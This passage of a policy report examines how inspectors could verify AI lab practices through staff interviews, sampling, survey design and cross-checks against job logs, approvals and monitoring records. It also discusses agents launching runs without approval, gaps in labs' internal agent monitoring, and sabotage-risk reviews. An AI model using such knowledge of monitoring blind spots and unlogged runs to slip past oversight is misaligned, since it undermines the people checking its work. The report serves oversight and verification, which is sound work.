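The number of interviews varies widely among existing inspectorates. For a site with 3,001 to 5,000 workers, Sedex recommends 75 interviews, 30 of them individual and the rest in groups of five. Its minimum for any site with more than 2,000 workers is 62. Auditors may also start from the square root of the workforce, which for 4,000 people would be 64.

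SA8000, a separate standard for working conditions, requires fewer interviews. *SAAS Procedure 200* (Scott, 2020) lists 25 individual interviews for a workforce of 3,001 to 6,000 and tells auditors to treat the required numbers as absolute minimums.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for far more when it assesses a power plant's safety culture, meaning how seriously managers and staff take safety when it competes with other goals. After a performance problem, its inspectors plan to interview about 20% of the staff and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and about 10% in the other major groups. They choose people at random within each group from the plant's rosters, including contractors. They also plan to interview every group head and all the managers above that level.

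The table applies these rules to the invented lab, treating each one as a random draw of individuals from the 4,000.

| Rule | Interviews | Chance of reaching one of the 12 | Chance if 5% of staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA8000 | 25 | 7% | 72% |
| SMETA | 75 | 20% | 98% |
| NRC, 10% of staff | 400 | 72% | over 99% |
| NRC, 20% of staff | 800 | 93% | over 99% |

Factory audits need only 25 or 75 interviews because many of the problems they look for, such as unpaid overtime or a locked fire exit, affect a large share of the workforce. Samples of that size would probably miss one automated project in a big lab. Even a sample of 132, the number of staff Anthropic surveyed in 2025, would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the twelve. The NRC's percentages are much closer to what is needed to find a rare practice. But its inspectors go to one plant that has already had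 trouble, while an AI inspectorate might have to cover several much larger organisations, most of which had done nothing wrong.

The SMETA figure is also somewhat high, because people interviewed in groups count the same as people interviewed alone. Few researchers would describe a breach in front of four colleagues. The NRC advises against group interviews on sensitive topics or when people worry about confidentiality.

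The NRC does use group interviews for a narrower concern, whether staff at a plant are afraid to report problems. Under its *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021), inspectors use the organisation chart to pick 8 to 12 people at random from the same work group, and talk to supervisors separately. They cover 10% to 20% of each work group or continue until they stop hearing anything new. Stopping when nothing new comes up suits a mood that most of a department shares, but it would be dangerous in the case of the twelve, because 30 interviews would have a 91% chance of missing all of them.

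Under the same procedure, inspectors interview some people individually: those involved in the original concern, their managers, and a few randomly chosen colleagues from their own and other groups. This would also work well at a lab, where an inspector who had found an odd run in the logs could interview the people who handled it, their manager, and several people with no known connection to it, who might reveal whether such runs are normal.

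Both kinds of inspectorate try to stop management from influencing the choice. Sedex allows only the auditor to select interviewees, and wants this done as close to the interview as possible so that nobody has time to coach them. At the start of a group interview, NRC inspectors check that the people they selected are there, and question any substitutes. But they do agree on substitutes with the plant for people who are on another shift, on holiday, ill or under "press of duty". In the week before a major release, a lab could plead press of duty for almost anybody, so an AI agreement would need a tighter rule, such as postponing the interview by a few days instead of replacing the person.

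The inspectorates are also careful about who learns interviewees' names. Sedex auditors never reveal which workers raised an issue, and they interview enough people that management can't work it out. Sources are harder to protect at a lab if the inspector finds twelve people through the records and interviews only them, which is another reason to include some staff chosen at random.

Auditors don't always conduct the required number of interviews. In 2022 SAAS, the body that accredits SA8000 auditors, warned that many audit firms were not interviewing enough workers at their annual checks. SAAS was partly at fault, because it had roughly doubled the length of each annual audit without doubling the number of interviews in its tables (*TN 001*, 2022).

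Under the SA8000 rules, the auditing firm keeps a list of everyone it has interviewed, withholds it from management and uses it to choose different people next time. An inspector who drew 75 new names on each of three visits to the invented lab would have a 50% chance of reaching at least one of the twelve, compared with 20% on a single visit. But the practice would have to last for all three visits, and if visits were annual, a lab could change how it uses agents several times before the third.

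## Asking questions that staff can answer accurately

Even the right person, trying to help, can give an inspector a wrong answer. A researcher may take "approve" to mean something the inspector didn't intend, or may have a clear view that doesn't fit any of the answers on a form. Often the question is about something nobody observed, such as how long last month's work would have taken without AI. Anthropic ran into most of these problems in early 2026, when it surveyed sixteen of its own staff about a new model.

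### A survey of sixteen people

The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it was close to automating research. The company's tests could no longer settle this, because the model did too well on most of them. So in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on the survey to argue that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model was likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

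Anthropic privately shared the survey questions with METR, whose *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* came out in May 2026. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all sixteen respondents had put it at 45%, which would be alarming, the survey would still have shown them all answering "Unlikely". METR rated this a significant issue.

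METR considered the survey's framing a minor concern. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter precautions. The opening line said that staff's answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording could plausibly have led people to understate what the model could do.

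Five of the sixteen nevertheless chose a higher answer. Anthropic then sent direct messages to only those five to clarify what they had meant. It reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but some of the other eleven could have misread the question too, and nobody asked them. The follow-up was therefore far more likely to lower the count of worrying answers than to raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

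One of the five never directly answered the question, even then. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In the summary of its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. It suggested stating that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

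METR recommended several changes to future surveys:

- Offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people give any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report what access each had to the model and for how long.
- Word the questions neutrally, without presenting the survey as a way to rule something out.

It also advised Anthropic to track other evidence, such as gains in the efficiency of its algorithms. Part of its concern was that staff can't easily judge what a model they have barely used might do with better tools.

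Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Given only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. A crude answer scale would have mattered more by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, again accepts that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

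An inspector who follows up on an answer because it seems odd should ask the same follow-up question of staff whose answers seemed fine. If someone avoids a question, the inspector should record it as unanswered.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR also doubted the survey because of its own earlier experiment. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

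Suppose a task would have taken an hour without AI. With AI it took about 71 minutes, but a typical developer would have believed that it would have taken 89 minutes without AI. The developer could have measured the 71 minutes with a clock, but had to estimate the time without AI, and that estimate was wrong.

The slowdown itself is out of date, because AI tools have improved greatly since. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld tasks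 they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

A participant in the first trial similarly recalls, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. An outside reanalysis of the second trial suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially.

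In the second trial, some developers couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. A lab researcher running six agents will have the same trouble, which is another reason for inspectors to ask for an account of the whole day.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from late November, participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back awkward tasks and didn't have to estimate anything. But the pilot compared two models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

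People may give more modest answers when asked about the same day's work, though the evidence is thin. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long an engineer would have needed without AI, which implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR also asked several of them, at the end of the day or the next morning, how many times faster they had been. All of them gave lower figures than the transcripts implied. METR thinks that the judge overestimated, and nobody knows the true figures. The staff also knew about the 2025 trial and may have lowered their answers because of it.

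### What "faster" can mean

The question "How much faster does AI make you?" has no single correct answer, even for a researcher with perfect memory. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who, before AI, completes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight code changes a day.

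- The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33.
- The new day's work would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.5.
- The value of a day's work has risen by a factor somewhere in between. If value is the square root of documents times changes, it is 1.41.

Those figures are close, but they can differ widely when AI greatly speeds up a low-value task. In another METR example, an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. If the rest of the week is unchanged, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI. The academic could truthfully claim to be 3.9 times faster, even though AI contributed only the website.

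METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers both kinds of question between February and April. The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Research on software as a whole found a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes the finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%.

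#### The fourfold claim

This ambiguity caused a dispute in 2026. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it reported that staff had put their productivity gain at about four times in a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the figure meant. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, that AI was worth as much as quadrupling the staff, or that AI was worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings.

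In Redwood's rough model, a fourfold labour speedup makes research about 2.15 times faster, because research also needs computing power. The model raises the labour speedup to the power 0.55, but this exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Roughly a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than research, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Redwood's own low-confidence estimate of the labour speedup was 1.55, and it suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees would also have said something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

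Thomas Kwa estimated a higher speedup without asking staff anything. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work contribute equally to research, an eightfold rise in code output implies a speedup of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowered this to around 2.5 to allow for some low-value code. A colleague replied that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and that half the code might be worth very little. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and, by the same formula, a speedup of 1.6, almost the same as Redwood's guess. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the new code is useful, which researchers could help clarify by describing what their code was for.

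Staff see even less of the pace of AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's outside assessment of Anthropic drew on roughly 15 interviews over 11 weeks. METR's headline estimate was that the pace had doubled, but its estimates ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Thresholds cause problems here too. Anthropic's public August report said the acceleration was "not yet" a factor of 2, but according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version called exceeding 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

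An inspector checking who directs the research doesn't need a speedup figure. If an agreement limited the pace of research, its drafters would have to choose one meaning of "faster" and state it in the question. METR advises putting such questions to managers or to people who study productivity. Redwood would favour employees who have thought carefully about the definitions over a representative sample. Both suggestions make sense for estimates, but they would be poor ways to find out what ordinary researchers read before they click "approve".

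### Events before estimates

Inspectors should first ask about specific recent events that the researcher witnessed, and only then ask for estimates. Someone who has just said "about a quarter" may choose examples that fit that figure.

The table gives some invented pairs of questions.

| Subject | Poor question | What goes wrong | Better question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of work | What percentage of your research do agents do? | The researcher has to choose a unit and guess a total | Take the last result you showed your team. Which parts did you work out yourself? |
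| Agents' share of work | How much faster does AI make you? | "Faster" has several meanings, and all of them need a comparison with work that never happened | What did you finish last week that you wouldn't have attempted without agents? |
| Approvals | Do you review runs before you approve them? | "Review" could mean a glance, and only one answer sounds respectable | Tell me about the last run you approved. What was on your screen at the time? |
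| Approvals | Did you authorise this run, as the policy requires? | The question supplies the safe answer | How did this run come to start? |
| Unlogged habits | Does your team ever depart from procedure? | People don't notice departures that have become normal | If I joined your team on Monday, which steps would you tell me not to bother with? |
| Unlogged habits | Do you make important decisions without writing them down? | The researcher has to decide what is important, and may hear an accusation | What did your team change its mind about last week, and where were you when that happened? |

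Once the researcher has described the event, the inspector can ask whether it was typical and then, if a number is still useful, ask for a range. "I don't know" has to be an acceptable answer, since people who feel obliged to give a number will guess. A single recent event may be unusual, so the inspector could ask about the last three or choose which one to discuss.

#### Cognitive interviewing

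Psychologists have tested the cognitive interview, a way to help people remember more of an event. Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed it in the 1980s for police officers questioning witnesses. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings and recall their state of mind at the time, then to report everything, however trivial. Later the witness recounts the event in a different order, such as backwards, and describes it from another person's viewpoint.

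*The Cognitive Interview* (Köhnken, Milne, Memon and Bull, 1999) combined 55 comparisons between this method and an ordinary interview, covering nearly 2,500 people. The cognitive interview raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. Accuracy was similar, with 85% of details correct in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones. An inspector who used the method could therefore expect a much fuller account, with more details to look for in the logs, though roughly one in seven would still be wrong.

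That may be optimistic for a lab, because the witnesses in such experiments had typically watched one distinctive event, such as a film of a robbery. A researcher who approves thirty similar requests a day may blend them together. Inspectors should probably not ask staff to describe events from a colleague's viewpoint, because a researcher who says what a colleague "must have seen" is guessing.

In survey design, a cognitive interview means asking a few people to think aloud while they answer a draft question, to find out how they understand it. Anthropic learned only from its follow-up messages that some of the sixteen respondents had been forecasting a different threshold. It might have discovered this before the survey if it had tried the question on three or four colleagues. An inspectorate could test its own questions on former lab staff with little effort.

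### Explaining work without AI help

An inspector could ask researchers to explain a piece of work instead of asking whether they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that do this in a meeting similar to the oral examination for a doctorate, but no lab has tried one yet.

The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They read the code, the results and the record of decisions for signs of what people understood at the time. They may use AI to learn the material, but they must know it well enough to run the meeting themselves. Then they draw up topics and possible follow-up questions.

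The staff hear about the audit only at that point. The meeting has to take place soon enough that they don't have time to learn what they never understood, though Bodkin and colleagues don't specify a number of days. If the lab misses the deadline, the result is "Unable to Assess", and the work stays on hold until the meeting happens.

The meeting lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must mention anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check that they have understood, and depart from their prepared questions when an answer sounds rehearsed.

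Staff must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. Good familiarity with the findings and their analysis is enough. Staff don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because often nobody in the field can. Only one person in the room needs to be able to answer each question. The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure. After a failure, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work, but individuals are not disciplined.

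#### Two invented audits

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which they drafted using Claude. In one, agents had written about 70% of a program that tries out many training settings and automatically passes the best resulting model to other teams. The team's leader described the design well and gave good reasons for it. When an auditor asked what happened to a run that stopped early, the leader said the program left it out of the ranking. A colleague checked the code and found that it filled in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knew whether that had ever happened, and the team failed. The team's routine indicators had all been good, including a human review of every change.

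In the other case, an engineer had repeated a test after one score jumped by six points. The engineer didn't know the cause, but could list three possibilities and explain why finding the right one would have delayed a release. The engineer admitted to the auditor that they couldn't justify discarding the first result and had never filed the problem in the bug tracker. This team passed because the engineer, despite showing poor judgement, understood the work well enough to see the flaw when the auditor raised it.

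That distinction would be useful to an inspector, because staff have less reason to bluff if they know that admitting a mistake won't make them fail. The distinction would be harder to maintain under an international agreement, because even if a lab told its staff that nobody would face discipline, they would still know that a bad answer might put their employer in breach.

#### What a failed explanation proves

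If nobody at the meeting can explain how a program treats unfinished runs, that is fairly good evidence that the lab can't currently rely on those people to notice when the program goes wrong. A confident answer that the code contradicts is stronger evidence than "I'd have to check", because it shows that someone misunderstood the program.

Failing to explain the program now is weaker evidence about whether anyone understood it at the time. The researcher may have understood it in March and forgotten it by December, or the one person who understood it may be on leave. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and answers in a second language. An inspector could also ask the researcher to explain work of similar age and difficulty that they did without agents. If they can't explain that either, forgetting is the more likely cause.

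A failure to explain the work also doesn't show that an agent made the decisions. People wrote code they couldn't later explain long before agents existed, and someone can direct a project closely while misunderstanding one part of it. If a rule required only that a human approve each run, the researcher might have complied without understanding anything. But if the rule required an informed decision, failing to explain a run approved the previous week would be serious evidence of a breach.

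Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because staff may have studied the work just before the meeting. Inspectors can make this harder by giving short notice and by asking what staff thought and did at the time, such as which result surprised them and what they did next. Someone who learned the work afterwards may know what the code does but not remember being surprised.

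## Checking what staff say against lab records

A researcher may describe a run convincingly and in detail and still be wrong about who approved it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, addresses this problem in its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*. Under that standard, auditors cannot conclude that one of a company's controls works from questioning its staff alone. An approval step for agent-launched runs is a control in this sense, so interviews with researchers would not be enough to show that it worked.

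More interviews wouldn't solve the problem, because under the same standard more evidence can't make up for poor quality. If forty researchers repeat a manager's assurance that somebody reviews every run, their statements don't independently confirm it.

Auditors also use different checks for false entries and missing ones. To test whether a recorded sale happened, an auditor starts from the entry in the accounts and looks for evidence of the sale. To find a debt the company left out, the auditor starts outside the accounts, perhaps with a supplier's invoice, and looks for the entry.

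An inspector at a lab would also have to work in both directions between records and testimony. Asking the people involved to explain an entry in the records tests whether the records mean what they seem to, and looking in the records for something a person described tests whether the records are complete.

### The order of work

1. Secure copies of the records before the interviews begin.
2. Interview staff without showing them the records.
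3. Check in both directions.
4. Sort the mismatches by what might explain them.
5. Return with questions.

The inspector should copy the records before interviewing staff, because an interview reveals what the inspector is interested in. If a researcher mentions that nobody approved a certain run, someone could add an approval to the system by the next day. Many computer systems also delete old logs automatically, so the inspector should ask on the first day what the lab deletes and when, and have it suspend the deletions.

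If a lab refuses to let copies of its research leave the building, inspectors could lock the copies in a room on site and take away only a hash of each file, which is a short string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different string, so the inspectors could later check whether anybody had altered the copy since they sealed it. The hash would not show whether somebody had falsified the file before then.

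Inspectors should copy settings and rules as well as logs. An automated reviewer's rules may have changed several times since the run in question, and without the version used then, nobody can tell what the reviewer would have blocked.

Auditors must also test whether the information a company gives them is accurate and complete. At a lab, the inspector should watch an engineer extract the list of agent-launched runs, or extract it independently, rather than accept a spreadsheet. The inspector should also ask how the search identifies those runs. If agents submit jobs under researchers' own accounts, a search for agents' accounts will miss most of them.

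Interviewers should get the researcher's own account before showing them any log. Someone who hears "You approved this at 14:05, didn't you?" will probably agree, whether or not they remember it. One way to prevent this is to have an inspector who hasn't seen the logs conduct the first interview. That inspector won't notice when an answer contradicts the logs, but a colleague can raise the contradiction at the second interview.

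### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | What a person typed and which commands the agent issued | What the person had decided before typing, or whether they read the output |
| Job submissions | That a job requested chips, how many, when and under which account | Whether a person or an agent was using the account, or why anybody wanted the run |
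| Code history | Which lines changed, when and under which account | Whether anybody understood the change |
| Approvals | That somebody using a certain account approved a request at a certain time | What they looked at first, or what they thought the approval covered |
| Messages | What people wrote to each other at the time | What they agreed aloud or on their own phones |
| Monitoring alerts | That a monitor flagged an action within its view | That nothing went wrong where there was no alert |
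| Chip-use counters | How much work the chips did in total | Which project the work served, or who directed it |

Approvals are the entries an inspector is most likely to overrate. The Center for Audit Quality, an American accounting body, advises that a signature on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review worked. It says auditors should instead look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate significant differences, and what they concluded (CAQ, 2019). For a run launched by an agent, the useful signs of review are a question to the agent, a changed setting or a rejected plan.

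Auditors can also repeat a control themselves, which they call reperformance. An inspector could give the settings of a few approved runs to an independent researcher and ask how long a proper review takes. If it takes about twenty minutes, and the lab's approver dealt with forty requests in an hour, the approver can't have reviewed most of them properly. Watching the approver at work would be less informative. The PCAOB cautions that observation covers only the moment it takes place, and that people may behave differently when watched.

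### One researcher's claim

Suppose a researcher who leads a team of six tells an inspector that she approves every run the team's agents launch. The inspector decides to check the claim for November.

The cluster's scheduling system lists 180 runs that agents launched that month. The inspector finds approvals under the staff member's name for 150 of them and none for the other 30. In her interview, the staff member had mentioned telling an agent early in the month that it could repeat any test that gave a noisy result. This is a standing approval, one of several ways a lab can authorise a run. The transcript contains the instruction, and 22 of the 30 runs came after it and fit its terms, so the inspector still has to find out whether the remaining 8 were authorised.

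She therefore approved 83% of the runs individually, or 96% if the standing approval counts. Whether her claim was true depends on what counts as approval under the agreement. If every run needs a fresh decision, the team broke the rule 30 times, or fewer if some of the 8 open runs have individual approvals elsewhere. If standing approvals are enough, only the 8 open runs could be violations. She may have been honest under either rule, because someone who has told an agent to go ahead can reasonably say that she approved what followed.

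The 150 approved runs need checking too. The inspector could pick 20 of them at random and ask her to explain what she looked at and what she considered changing. If she had approved 20 or more of the 150 without reviewing them, a random 20 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing all of those. So if she explains all 20 well, the inspector can be fairly confident that she reviewed most of the runs, though she could easily have approved a dozen without review.

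This reasoning works only if the inspector chooses the 20 at random. If the inspector had picked her ten fastest approvals and she couldn't explain four of them, that would not mean 40% of all her approvals were empty. Under AS 1105, auditors likewise can't take results from items they selected for a particular characteristic and project them to the whole population.

#### From memory to the log

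So far, the inspector has checked only runs that appear in the records. To test whether there were more than the 180 recorded runs, the inspector asks her and her five colleagues, separately, to describe runs that agents launched in November. They describe 20 different runs. The inspector finds 17 of them in the scheduling system, but the other three, or 15%, are missing.

With only 20 runs, the true share missing from the records could be very different from 15%, and the 95% confidence interval is 3% to 38%. If 3% of all runs were missing, a random sample of 20 would include three or more missing runs about one time in forty. If 38% were missing, it would include three or fewer about as often. If staff had recalled 60 runs and 9 were missing, the interval would narrow to roughly 7% to 27%.

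If 15% of runs were missing from the records, the real total for November would be about 212, with 32 unlogged. At the ends of the interval, about 6 or about 110 runs would be unlogged. Six would be a minor record-keeping problem, but if 110 were missing, the inspector would have been checking approvals on only about 60% of the runs.

Even this wide interval is valid only if the 20 runs are a random sample of everything the agents launched, and they aren't. People remember runs that were large, went wrong or caused an argument. Large runs are also hard to keep out of a scheduling system, because other teams are waiting for the same chips. If the recalled runs are better recorded than most, the true missing share is higher than 15%. It could also be lower, since people may remember a run outside the normal system because somebody had to make special arrangements for it. Nobody can recall a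 run that an agent started and finished overnight without telling anyone, so the sample excludes the runs that would most worry a treaty's drafters.

The three missing runs may also be connected. If all three belonged to one side project, the inspector has found one gap rather than three. Staff may have misremembered some of them, too. In experiments on the cognitive interview, about 15% of the details witnesses gave were wrong, so one or two of the recalled runs may never have taken place as described.

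The inspector could get closer to a random sample by choosing the times instead of letting staff choose the runs. For example, they might pick ten half-days in November at random and ask each person what their agents were running then. Staff would remember less, but the runs they remembered would be more typical.

Inspectors can use the chips' own activity counters to check whether the job log is complete, without relying on anyone's memory. Suppose the team has 2,000 chips, which could supply 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs used 1.2 million and the counters show 0.14 million hours of idleness, 0.1 million chip-hours are unexplained. That would be enough for ten runs of 10,000 chip-hours each. But the counters wouldn't cover chips that the lab had rented elsewhere and not declared.

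### Explaining the mismatches

Most mismatches at a busy lab will probably have ordinary causes. The table lists some innocent and guilty explanations, with evidence that would help tell them apart.

| Mismatch | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run has no approval | The system restarted an approved run after a crash, or somebody approved the run aloud | An agent launched it without permission, or the team had stopped asking | Whether the settings match an approved run, and whether messages from that day mention it |
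| An approval is dated after the run began | The approver agreed in chat and filled in the form later | Somebody added the approval on hearing of the inspection | The chat itself, and whether late approvals cluster just after the lab learned of the visit |
| Staff recall a run that isn't in the log | They have the wrong month, the run never got beyond a plan, or the log has expired | Somebody deleted the entry or used undeclared chips | Saved models and output files, gaps in the sequence of job numbers, and colleagues' separate accounts |
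| A transcript is missing | The agent worked on a platform that keeps none | Somebody switched off logging for that job | Who changed the logging setting, when, and whether the change affected other jobs |
| Several people give the same account in the same words | They attended the same training course | Somebody coached them | Whether they can add details that no briefing would cover, such as what went wrong that afternoon |

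Some evidence separates the explanations much better than other evidence. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose one lab in fifty is hiding forbidden runs, and staff recall at least one unlogged run at 90% of those labs and 60% of honest ones. Such a recollection raises the chance that a lab is hiding something only from 2% to 3%. Suppose the inspector also finds a gap in the job numbers at the time staff remember the run. If such gaps turn up at 40% of labs with something to hide and 1% of honest ones, the chance rises to 55%. An inspector who doesn't know how often honest labs produce a certain mismatch should be slow to accuse anyone because of it.

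#### Returning with questions

In the invented case, the inspector goes back to the researcher with the eight open runs and the three missing ones. Five of the eight are approved runs that the system restarted after they crashed, and their settings match the originals. A colleague approved two more in chat while the researcher was on leave. Nobody on the team can explain the last one, which began at two in the morning and ran for nine hours.

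The inspector finds two of the three missing runs. One happened in October, and the other ran under a shared account that the lab's search had left out. When the inspector adds that account to the search, 14 more runs appear, none of which has an approval.

One person's memory of one run has therefore led the inspector to 14 runs that the records check would have missed. The inspector should also find out whether the same search left out shared accounts on other teams. Similarly, when two sources conflict, auditors must do the work needed to resolve the conflict and consider how it affects the rest of the audit.

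The inspector should report the run that nobody can explain and the run that never turned up as unresolved. Counting them as innocent because that seems likely would repeat the mistake METR (2026) found in Anthropic's sixteen-person survey, in which the company counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Inspectors need the right to return to the lab for these checks. METR planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises investigating agents' behaviour, but had to return twice because of limitations in the data.

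#### Linking survey answers to usage data

Checking one team's runs by hand is slow. In June 2026 Anthropic described a way to link survey answers to usage data. An inspectorate could use the same idea to compare what staff say with records across a whole lab.

For example, inspectors could ask 400 researchers on how many of the past five working days an agent launched a run for them, then compare each answer with the scheduling system's log. Suppose 350 answers are within a day of the logged figure and 50 are not. If the 50 are scattered across the lab, faulty memory is the likely cause. If 40 of them come from two teams whose members all report more days than the log shows, the log is probably missing some of those teams' runs, and inspectors could interview those teams next.

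Whoever links staff answers to lab records can tell who gave each answer. Researchers will answer more freely if the inspectors hold the key that connects names to answers and the lab never sees it. The method works only for things that both a person and a machine can count, such as runs.

### When the records are at fault

Logs have weaknesses, and some are hard to notice from the log alone. An inspector who finds a conflict between a researcher's account and a log therefore can't assume that the log is right.

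A lab may monitor only part of its agents' work. For example, Anthropic's figure of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week comes from its most-used internal platform. If there are no alerts from other platforms, agents may have behaved well there, or their work may not have been monitored. Rein and Kaufman found gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its own agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). An inspector should therefore ask the lab for a list of the platforms on which agents can work and how each is monitored, then ask researchers which platforms they use. If a researcher names one that isn't on the list, the lab's monitoring staff may not know about it either.

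Agents also write some of the records. A researcher may ask an agent to summarise a night's work and save the summary in the project's files. Each transcript has thousands of lines, so the inspector will be tempted to read the summary instead. If the researcher also prepared for the interview by reading the summary, the testimony and the record will agree. This would look like confirmation from two sources, but both accounts came from one agent. To test a summary, the inspector has to compare it with the commands the agent issued and the files it produced. Auditors similarly treat original documents as more reliable than copies or conversions.

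Lastly, the lab may black out parts of the records. Some redaction is reasonable, since an experiment's settings may give away a valuable idea, but its effect depends on who sees the full version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the risk that its models would undermine the work they do). METR could therefore judge what the public would be missing.

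An inspector who saw only a redacted log could check much less. An agreement could let labs hide what an experiment was about but require them to show every entry, with its time, its size and the names of the people involved. With those details, an inspector could count the 180 runs in the November case and match 150 of them to approvals. Somebody would still have to read the unredacted entries for the other 30 to see which stayed within a standing approval such as "repeat any noisy test".

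### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the nearest real case to the inspection described here. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to list its shares, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's internal capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

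#### Data and estimates

METR saw far more than outsiders normally do. A list of the data, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes from METR, includes:

- measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in each domain
- benchmark scores for internal models
- analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work
- forecasts of a future model's metrics

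METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, as Lorica reports, and held about fifteen interviews. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public support for the estimate is a composite of many benchmark scores, which METR estimated had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounted only for uncertainty about each model's score, not for the choice of models.

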